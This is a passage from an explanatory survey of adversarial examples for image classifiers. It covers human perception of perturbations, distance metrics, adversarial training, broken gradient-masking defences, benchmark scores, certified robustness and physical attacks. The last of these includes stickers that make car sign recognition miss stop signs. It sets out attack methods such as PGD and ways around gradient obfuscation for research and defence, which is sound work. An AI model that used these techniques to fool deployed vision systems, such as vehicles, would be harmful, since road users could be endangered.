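Most participants were less accurate when the perturbation was the right way up: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimate that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in what is almost certainly the same experiment, since the participant numbers match.

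Another condition tested whether the perturbation merely made the pictures harder to see. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Poor image quality alone wouldn't favour either label, but people chose the one the attacker wanted more than half the time for all three pairs of classes.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether perturbations also affect people who have more than a brief look. They showed pairs of pictures with no time limit, using perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment with 389 participants, both pictures in a pair came from the same photograph, with one perturbed towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck". Participants had to pick the more cat-like picture in some rounds and the more truck-like one in others.

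The picture people chose changed with the question, so a preference for the sharper or cleaner picture can't explain the results. Across all perturbation budgets, people chose the picture whose perturbation matched the question 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

The table compares people with networks that had no part in making the perturbations.

| Test | Budget | Effect on people | Effect on networks |
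|---|---|---|---|
| Brief view, compared with the upside-down perturbation | 32/255 | 4–9 points more errors | 72–89 points more errors |
| Pair of pictures, no time limit | 2/255 | 52% chose the matching picture | 85.3% chose it |

At 2/255, people were 2 percentage points above chance (50%), while the network was 35 points above it. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute a little of the gap to inattentive participants and most of it to real differences between people and networks. When people named single pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

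Changes of two grey levels can sway people's answers in a forced choice, so they are not imperceptible in the strictest sense, but they don't make people mistake an omelette for a cat. The result also gives some support to the feature account, since patterns that mean nothing outside one network shouldn't push people towards the same class as the network.

Earlier studies used more obvious changes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone tested people on digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered, and on photographs with a small patch of noise near the border. Veerabadran and colleagues cite critics who found that people and networks agreed only weakly in such tests, and that the agreement depended on the choice of images.

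### Other ways to measure a change

A better measure would give a small value to a shifted stroke and a large value to a change that turns a 3 into a 5. Researchers have tried several alternatives.

Learned perceptual distances compare two images by the values they produce in the units of a trained network. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested it with human viewers on seven kinds of attack, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, spatial distortions and recolouring. LPIPS distance correlated fairly well with how easily people noticed the changes, so a single limit on it can cover attacks that would otherwise need separate limits.

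*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes an experiment on when people first notice a difference between images. Neither pixel norms nor distances computed inside deep networks matched people's judgements. The ℓ3 norm came closest, but it still varied considerably. The two studies can both be right, because a distance may follow the general trend across attacks and still fail to predict when a particular picture starts to look different.

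A defender who limits perturbations with a learned distance also has to protect the network that computes it, because that network can be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used sets of three images, an original and two distorted versions, for which people had judged which version looked more like the original. Hardly visible perturbations could make a metric reverse its ranking of the two versions. In one example, the root-mean-square change was only 3.53 grey levels.

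Recent work still uses these distances without asking viewers whether they can see the change. In their 2026 study of ℓ1 attacks, Shirian and colleagues found that capping the change to each value lowered LPIPS and a similar measure, DISTS, at selected settings on ImageNet. They warn that a lower distance doesn't show that the change is invisible to people.

Another approach is to limit spatial transformations directly, for example by allowing shifts of a few pixels and rotations of a few degrees. This covers the harmless changes that are very large when measured by a norm, but an attacker can use transformations it doesn't cover.

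Sharif and colleagues point out a difficulty with combining limits, such as a norm limit and a spatial limit. Requiring an image to pass both still excludes harmless changes that fail either one, while requiring it to pass only one admits every harmful change that either limit would allow.

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, treats brightness as a pile of earth. It multiplies each amount moved by the distance it travels, then finds the cheapest way to turn one image into the other. For the white stroke described earlier, which has 40 units of brightness, the results are:

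| Shift | ℓ2 length | Wasserstein cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 6.3 | 40 |
| 2 pixels | 8.9 | 80 |
| 5 pixels | 8.9 | 200 |

The ℓ2 length of the change stops growing once the old and new strokes no longer overlap, while the Wasserstein distance keeps rising as the stroke moves farther. This distance takes more computation, because each comparison requires solving an optimisation problem. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* found that the Wasserstein distance did not match people's judgements.

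SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and gives identical images a score of 1. Sharif and colleagues found that the slightly transformed horse scored only 0.36. Pictures of two different animals scored 0.89, which was higher than the 0.77 for one of those pictures and a noisy copy of itself.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They define a perfect distance as one that always puts images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels. Anyone who had one could label every new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

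### What a norm bound is good for

A norm bound doesn't have to match human vision to be useful. If the budget is below ε*, every image in the ball has the same true label, so a classifier whose output changes inside the ball misclassifies at least one of them. Stability in a small ball is therefore necessary for a reliable classifier, but not sufficient.

This argument requires only that the bound be small enough to preserve the true label, so it holds even if the change influences people. A change of 2/255 may shift people's answers in a forced choice by two percentage points, but a picture of an omelette still shows an omelette, and a classifier should label it as one. A bound of 0.3 on MNIST doesn't always preserve the true label.

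A norm is also exact and quick to compute. Two research groups can check the same claim without recruiting viewers, and mathematicians can prove results about every point in the ball. Shirian and colleagues credit the convention with making comparisons across attacks and models reproducible. A learned distance gives comparable results only if everyone uses the same network to measure it.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that training networks with even a cautious norm bound does harm. Networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on digits altered so that their correct label changed. The researchers suggest that trying to achieve general robustness through robustness to norm-bounded attacks may be futile.

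But those digits had changed by 0.3 or 0.4, far more than the limit of 0.1 used in training. Requiring the networks to be stable within 0.1 was not itself mistaken, but the training also made them too stable under larger changes, where it had set no requirement. This is a reason to test classifiers on images that people say have changed class, and not to rely on norm-bounded training alone.

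## How robust have image classifiers become since 2013?

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has 0% accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best published defences now reach about 75% under the same limit, up from about 44% in 2017. Most of the progress comes from adversarial training, which Szegedy and colleagues first tried on MNIST and which later researchers redesigned to use a faster and stronger attack.

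### Training against the worst case

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training as a search for the weights with the lowest robust risk. This is a min-max problem, with a maximisation over the perturbation inside a minimisation over the weights. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it as usual, but on the attacked images. The two steps alternate, so each batch of training images gets new perturbations made against the latest weights.

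The inner attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the norm ball around the image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the ball by resetting any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value.
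5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

For CIFAR-10 the team used seven steps of 2 grey levels each and limited the total change in each pixel to 8. A pixel with an original value of 100 can range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it to 106. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient only once, so it can't respond to such a change.

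Training against that one-step attack failed at large budgets. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations the attack produces but had no resistance to PGD.

Each training step treats the perturbed image as fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it, even though the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima, where the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

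The method also relies on PGD getting close to the true maximum. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. An isolated point with a far higher loss could still exist, and random restarts would probably miss it.

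Network size also affects whether adversarial training works. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks classified well after ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, the team made a standard network's layers ten times wider.

### The 2017 baseline

The table shows how the wide CIFAR-10 network did at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
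| none | 87.3% |
| one large step | 56.1% |
| 7 small steps | 50.0% |
| 20 small steps | 45.8% |
| 7 small steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| 7 small steps, computed on an ordinary network | 86.0% |

Perturbations made for an ordinary network hardly affected the network trained to resist perturbations. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% accuracy on unmodified images, so training for resistance lowered that accuracy by about eight percentage points.

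A stronger set of attacks, described below, later lowered the network's measured accuracy only slightly, from 45.8% to 44.04%. Few defences from those years lost so little when retested.

### Defences that only stopped the attack

Many early defences appeared to work because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that existed. For example, a filter might round each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and a gradient search has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still alter the rounded value and may change the label.

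Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, and a way around each:

- **Shattered gradients** come from steps such as rounding, which have no useful slope. The attacker runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as though the filter returned its input unchanged.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes to the image or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
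- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from defences that run a long correction procedure on each image. The attacker searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the procedure leaves the image as it is.

They applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set. Without the adversarial training some designers had added, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last.

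The other two defences used adversarial training. The 2017 network kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of about 8/255, and a variant kept 15% against perturbations about half that size.

Athalye and colleagues also warn that something is wrong with a test if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random guessing finds errors that a gradient search misses. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since it could replace the whole picture, and raising the limit should never make an attack less successful.

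New defences can still appear more robust than they are. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes a final layer that compares an image's features with a typical set of features for each class. The layer builds these sets partly from the network's own provisional labels, so a tiny change to the image can make the layer's output jump. Wang warns that testing the defence with ordinary gradient attacks would give a false sense of security. Wang therefore attacks several smoother stand-ins for the defence, including the original network, and tests the resulting perturbations on the defence itself.

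### A common test

Breaking defences one by one takes expert work, and until 2020 each new paper mostly chose its own attacks. AutoAttack replaced that choice with a fixed set of four, which Scionis and colleagues list:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself, so a careless setting can't weaken it.
- **Auto-PGD with a ratio of score differences** uses a loss that stays the same if a network multiplies all its scores by 1,000. That multiplication can flatten the cross-entropy gradient to almost nothing.
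- **Fast Adaptive Boundary** looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary.
- **Square** changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so a spoiled gradient doesn't stop it.

Croce and colleagues accept a model for the RobustBench ranking only if it generally has non-zero gradients, gives the same output every time and doesn't run an optimisation on each image. These rules largely exclude the three kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues broke, because a fixed test is least reliable for them. The benchmark also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, so an entry's score can still fall.

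RobustBench's standings in late 2020 show why a common test was needed. Of the 45 CIFAR-10 defences listed, 16 ranked below the 2017 network. One of these, published at ICLR 2020, classified 93.79% of clean images correctly but only 0.26% under attack.

### The record

The table gives scores for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Two entries from 2024 use the same network design, WideResNet-94-16. One is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, and the other adds a method called *MeanSparse*.

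| Model | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader in late 2020 | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-94-16 with *MeanSparse* | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The score rose by 22 points in the three years to 2020 and by 9 points in the next four. Clean accuracy improved along with it.

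The last row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 comparison of the models on RobustBench. The model in that row was the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models, none of which dates from after 2024. The top ImageNet model, a large vision transformer that also uses *MeanSparse*, had 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. The ImageNet budget is only 4/255, so this robust accuracy isn't directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 scores.

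*MeanSparse* modifies a network that has already been trained. It replaces values inside the network that lie close to their average with that average, which removes small variations. This could block a perturbation, but it could also block the gradient an attacker needs. The extra point and a half may therefore not all be robustness, and an attack tailored to the method might reduce the gain. The model's measured accuracy already depends on the attack, since it is 78.21% under PGD with 50 steps, three points higher than under AutoAttack.

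### What more computing could buy

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so recent defences also train on synthetic ones from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far larger networks, more images and better images could take adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results:

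loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The loss combines performance on clean and perturbed images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which the team measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a value of 0 means a perfect match. Their generators had FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65.

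Training took about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for a language model. The difference is so large because a convolutional network reuses each weight across the image and every training step includes a ten-step attack.

For a fixed amount of computing, the formula gives the best split between network size and data. With good synthetic images, both should grow at roughly the same rate. A hundred times more computing calls for about 9 times as many weights and 11 times as many images.

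By this measure, the previous record holder was too large and was trained on too little data. A network with 79 million weights scored 71.59% using the same amount of training computation as the older network, which had 267 million weights and scored 70.69%. The network that scored 73.71% used more computation than either, over 10²¹ operations, and was trained on 300 million different synthetic images.

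The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as were used for the best network. Running them on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would take about 3,000 years.

The details of such a long extrapolation deserve little trust, because all the networks belonged to one family, WideResNet, and the forecast assumes today's training method. Three versions of the formula gave similar results, which supports the fit to the existing data but not the extrapolation far beyond it. Scaling the current method takes a very large amount of compute to gain a few points, so large improvements probably have to come from better methods.

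### Images that fool people too

A ceiling below 100% could result from a flaw in the formula, or from some attacked images no longer showing the labelled object. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The network got about 630 of these wrong even without a perturbation. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the clean ones.

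Every person did worse on the attacked versions, by at least 21%. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 1,902 images valid and 727 invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

This is direct evidence that the usual CIFAR-10 budget can change what a photograph shows. Earlier experiments with photographs needed larger changes. The difference probably comes from the network under attack, since a perturbation has to alter features that people also use to fool a robust network, while faint static is enough to fool an ordinary one.

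| Images counted | Best network | Best network's correct answers plus people's |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| The 9,273 valid ones | 79.49% | 96.46% |

The last column is an estimate of human accuracy. It assumes that people would get right every image that the network got right, which makes the estimate slightly too high. It does not measure how people would do against perturbations designed to fool them.

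The 90.46% is very close to the predicted ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues take each number as support for the other. The match is only modest evidence, because the set of invalid images depends on which network the attack targets, and a better network might produce more of them. There were also only three judges, all from the team.

Only 727 of the network's 2,629 errors are on invalid images. People could still recognise the other 1,902 images, so most of the gap between 74% and 100% accuracy is a real failure of the network.

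### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks report clean accuracy but rarely give an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel calculated the difference between the two for 186 models from RobustBench. CIFAR-100, which appears in the table, is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of similar design |
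|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The first gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, since the best ordinary models often have newer designs. The second gap is fairer but approximate. For about half the models, Bunzel found no published score for the exact design and used the score of a similar one. Many robust networks were also trained on extra data that their ordinary counterparts did not have, which would hide part of the loss.

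These averages include old and weak defences. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary one by 5.9 points on average, and the ten most robust ImageNet models trail by 13.1. When accuracy is high, a gap of a few points can multiply the number of mistakes. The CIFAR-10 record holder, with 93.6% accuracy, makes about 640 mistakes on 10,000 unmodified pictures, while the best ordinary model makes 50.

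### What one norm and one budget leave out

All the record scores so far are for one norm and one budget. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust models under four norms, using groups of minimum-distance attacks. For each image they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack in the group found.

Two of the CIFAR-10 networks can be compared directly because the same researchers trained both, using the same design, ResNet-18. The table also includes a third network, trained against three norms at once.

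| Trained against | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| ℓ2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker turn a dozen values from black to white. The network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations saw no such large changes to single values during training, and it fails on nearly all the images. The main ℓ∞ ranking doesn't measure robustness under other norms. On ImageNet, two networks with almost equal ℓ∞ scores, 45.3% and 46.1%, scored 4.8% and 25.6% under an ℓ2 budget of 3.

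Which network is more robust also depends on the budget. The network in the last row of the table scores 11 points lower than a leading ℓ∞-trained network at the standard ℓ2 budget, but higher at larger ones.

The new attacks also provide a check on AutoAttack. On 13 held-out models, they lowered the standard ℓ2 scores by 1.5 points on average, but AutoAttack remained slightly stronger under ℓ∞. The published ℓ∞ scores are therefore probably close to the lowest that known attacks can achieve. However, the new attacks all follow gradients, so like earlier attacks, they would miss errors when a model's gradients are unreliable.

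### Guarantees from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within some distance changes the label, so it also holds against future attacks. Exact proofs are infeasible for large networks, but randomised smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds separate Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often.

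The guarantee comes from the overlap between two clouds of noisy images, one around x and one around x + r. If r is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, and the network's answers on one can't differ much from its answers on the other. Let p_A be the probability of the top label under noise, and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the top label stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

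R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.125 × 2.56 ≈ 0.32

At worst, a perturbation of length 0.32 could make the top two labels tie. One half that long could cut the top label's share from 90% to 74% and raise the runner-up's to 26%.

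Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the user estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance of error. The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is above 0.9999, which gives a radius of about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Each such certificate requires 100,000 runs of the network.

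An ℓ2 guarantee is also weak when translated into ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.32 covers every change of up to 1.5 grey levels per value. Covering the standard 8 grey levels would take a radius of 1.74. Adding more noise would make that radius possible, but even at σ = 1, where the noise's standard deviation equals the whole range from black to white, the network would have to give the same label to 96% of the noisy copies.

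## What does the finding mean for classifiers in use?

Szegedy and colleagues' finding supports one claim about the reliability of classifiers in use and another about their security, and people often confuse the two. The reliability claim, that a network with high test accuracy may still fail on images very close to the test images, follows directly from the measurements. The security claim is that someone may cause such failures on purpose, which also depends on attackers' goals, what access they have and whether they have an easier way to achieve those goals.

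### How 95% accuracy and 0% accuracy fit together

Suppose a classifier mislabels 500 of 10,000 unperturbed CIFAR-10 photographs, so its clean accuracy is 95%. For each of the other 9,500, the nearest mislabelled image is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels. This is within the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, so robust accuracy is 0%. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues studied has almost the same two scores.

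The two scores can differ so much because the norm ball contains so many pictures. With a budget of 8 grey levels, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, so the ball around one photograph contains up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, different 8-bit pictures. A photograph counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels all of them correctly, whereas clean accuracy is measured on the original alone.

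A worst-case accuracy of 0% doesn't mean that most small changes cause errors. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objects that this measure gives the same score to an undefended network and to a defence that blocks most, but not all, perturbations of every image. The difference matters little against an attacker who can find the remaining perturbations, but it matters a great deal to someone worried about accidental changes, which aren't chosen to cause errors.

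### Do adversarial perturbations say anything about accidents?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial perturbations and errors in random noise have the same source. Their argument starts with a flat decision boundary at a distance d from an image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image in every direction at once, but only the movement towards the boundary can change the label. That movement also has standard deviation σ, so the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is

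μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, used earlier for randomised smoothing. If noise of 0.1 causes errors on 1% of copies, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. So a 1% error rate in noise implies that a perturbation 24 times shorter than the noise can cause an error, even without strange pockets of error near the image.

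Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they measured the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and the distance to the nearest error a gradient attack could find. For most images, the results were close to the formula's prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest error with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so the errors found with random noise aren't always the nearest ones.

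A theorem links a classifier's errors in noise to its errors under small perturbations, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of a photograph wrong, with μ below one half, then half of those copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem doesn't cover the clean photograph, for which the link is only an observed pattern. That pattern has at least one exception, the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, which withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

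If the two kinds of error are related, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues checked this on a benchmark of 15 corruptions, including blur, fog and low contrast, at five levels of severity. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did better overall than an ordinary one, and on blurred images it also did better than a network trained on random noise. But at the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. It also did much worse than the ordinary network in severe fog.

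Training on random noise also gave some protection against small perturbations, and its effects were similarly mixed. The table shows the average accuracy of two ImageNet networks of the same design.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Gaussian noise, then JPEG compression | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
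| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Low contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Robustness to small changes carries over to noise and blur but not to fog or low contrast. One plausible reason is that a network trained not to respond to changes of a few grey levels also stops responding to the picture's own details when fog reduces them to differences that small.

The second row shows that JPEG compression can affect a classifier much as an attack does. Saving the noisy pictures as JPEG files changed them in ways people could hardly see, yet it removed most of the benefit of training with noise. At the highest noise level, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% to 10%. The network labelled one noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence but labelled the compressed copy "submarine". The compression wasn't an adversarial perturbation, because nobody had chosen it to cause an error, but the user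 of such a classifier would have the same problem.

Testing a classifier on noisy images is also an easy way to check a claimed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had only made gradients useless to attackers, and none of them improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

### Would a real attacker need invisible changes?

Many papers on defences cite security as the motivation. Under their usual rules, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm ball. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would have to obey these rules. They sorted attackers by what each could submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

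| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| a given image with changes nobody can see | none found |
| a given image with any change that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| anything that doesn't look suspicious | a disguised face at a guarded entrance |
| anything that carries a certain content | spam or malware |
| anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

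People who watch a pirated match will put up with cropping or a thick border, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes. An invisible change may help an attacker avoid detection for longer, but none of these attacks depend on invisibility.

Gilmer and colleagues apply the same test to the most popular example in the literature, a stop sign altered to mislead a self-driving car. An attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in storms, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

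In a "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary, unperturbed pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on such pictures, as adversarial training usually does, makes this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changed the rest of the background by as much as they liked. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the digit at a random angle. Half the time, it found an error within six tries.

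### Replies to the objection

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the same paper, disagreed with the argument about the test set and replied in a section of his own. He thinks the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He proposes choosing a classifier based on how often it will face an attacker.

The 2017 CIFAR-10 results show how this works. The ordinary network had 95.2% clean accuracy and, like other ordinary networks, is assumed here to have 0% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network had 87.1% and 44.0%. If an attacker perturbs a share q of the images, the two are equally accurate when

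95.2 · (1 − q) = 87.1 · (1 − q) + 44.0 · q

This gives q = 8.1/52.1, or about 16%. The robust network is the better choice only if attackers perturb more than 16% of the images, use the full budget and know the network's weights. In a graph in the paper, the threshold for a different defence is 7.1%. A spam filter may well face that many attacks, but software that sorts holiday photographs doesn't. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, which is wrong for a filter that protects something valuable.

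Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues give three reasons to measure robustness, and only the first involves a real attacker. That reason is to defend against attacks, though they concede that attackers may have little financial motive to make cars misread signs. The second is to find rare failures, since random events probably won't make a system fail if a determined adversary can't. The third is to compare machines with people, since a classifier can match human accuracy on ordinary pictures but do worse than random guessing on perturbed ones.

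They also accept that norm bounds are "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but argue that a classifier that fails within a norm bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) takes a similar view and treats the norm-bounded test as a simpler stand-in for worst-case behaviour in general.

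This argument is sound for an attacker who can upload a file, because anyone free to make large changes can also make small ones. It's weaker for an attacker who has to work through a camera, which may not record a change of one or two grey levels. A network that passes the norm-bounded test may still have no resistance to changes outside the bound, as the background attack on MNIST shows. Gilmer and colleagues are right that norm-bounded scores are weak evidence about security in most applications, but their objection doesn't affect the claim about reliability.

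### Printed photographs

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether perturbed images still fool a classifier when photographed. They perturbed ImageNet images, printed them on an office printer, photographed the prints with a phone and ran the photos through Inception v3, the network they had attacked. Each row of the table comes from a separate random sample of 102 images.

| Attack and ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy on perturbed files | Accuracy on photographed prints | Same, without perturbation |
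|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| One step, 2/255 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label, 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

At the larger budget, the coarse one-step perturbation remained almost as effective after printing. The network misclassified nearly two thirds of those prints, though it also misclassified a fifth of the unperturbed prints. The attack with many steps was far stronger on the digital images but lost most of its effect when they were printed, probably because it depended on fine details that the printer and camera blurred. The most effective attack on digital images may therefore not be the most effective in the physical world.

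Attackers can allow for these distortions in advance. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) did so for ℓ∞ bounds of 2 to 16 grey levels and reports zero accuracy on the photographed prints in many cases, where attacks that ignored the printer had failed. The experiment used only six pictures, so it shows that such perturbations exist but not how common they are.

In both experiments, the perturbation stays within a norm bound only in the file sent to the printer. The printer and the camera then change the picture by amounts that the bound doesn't limit.

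### Road signs

The best-known physical test did not use a norm-bounded perturbation. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. This worked in every image from their stationary tests and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Their search penalised the norm of the change but set no limit on it. The stickers are easy to see, but they were designed to look like graffiti so that drivers would ignore them.

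Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves and knew its weights. Its task was also easier than that of a car's system, because it received pictures already cropped to the sign, while a car needs a detector that first finds the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection. Eykholt's team later extended their method to a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, the sign recognition in a car.

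In a larger test, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried sticker attacks on four recent car models from leading US brands (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They rebuilt three published attacks and designed each one against two public detectors. They then drove the cars past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs to see whether the stickers would stop the car from showing the sign to the driver. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, with three runs each.

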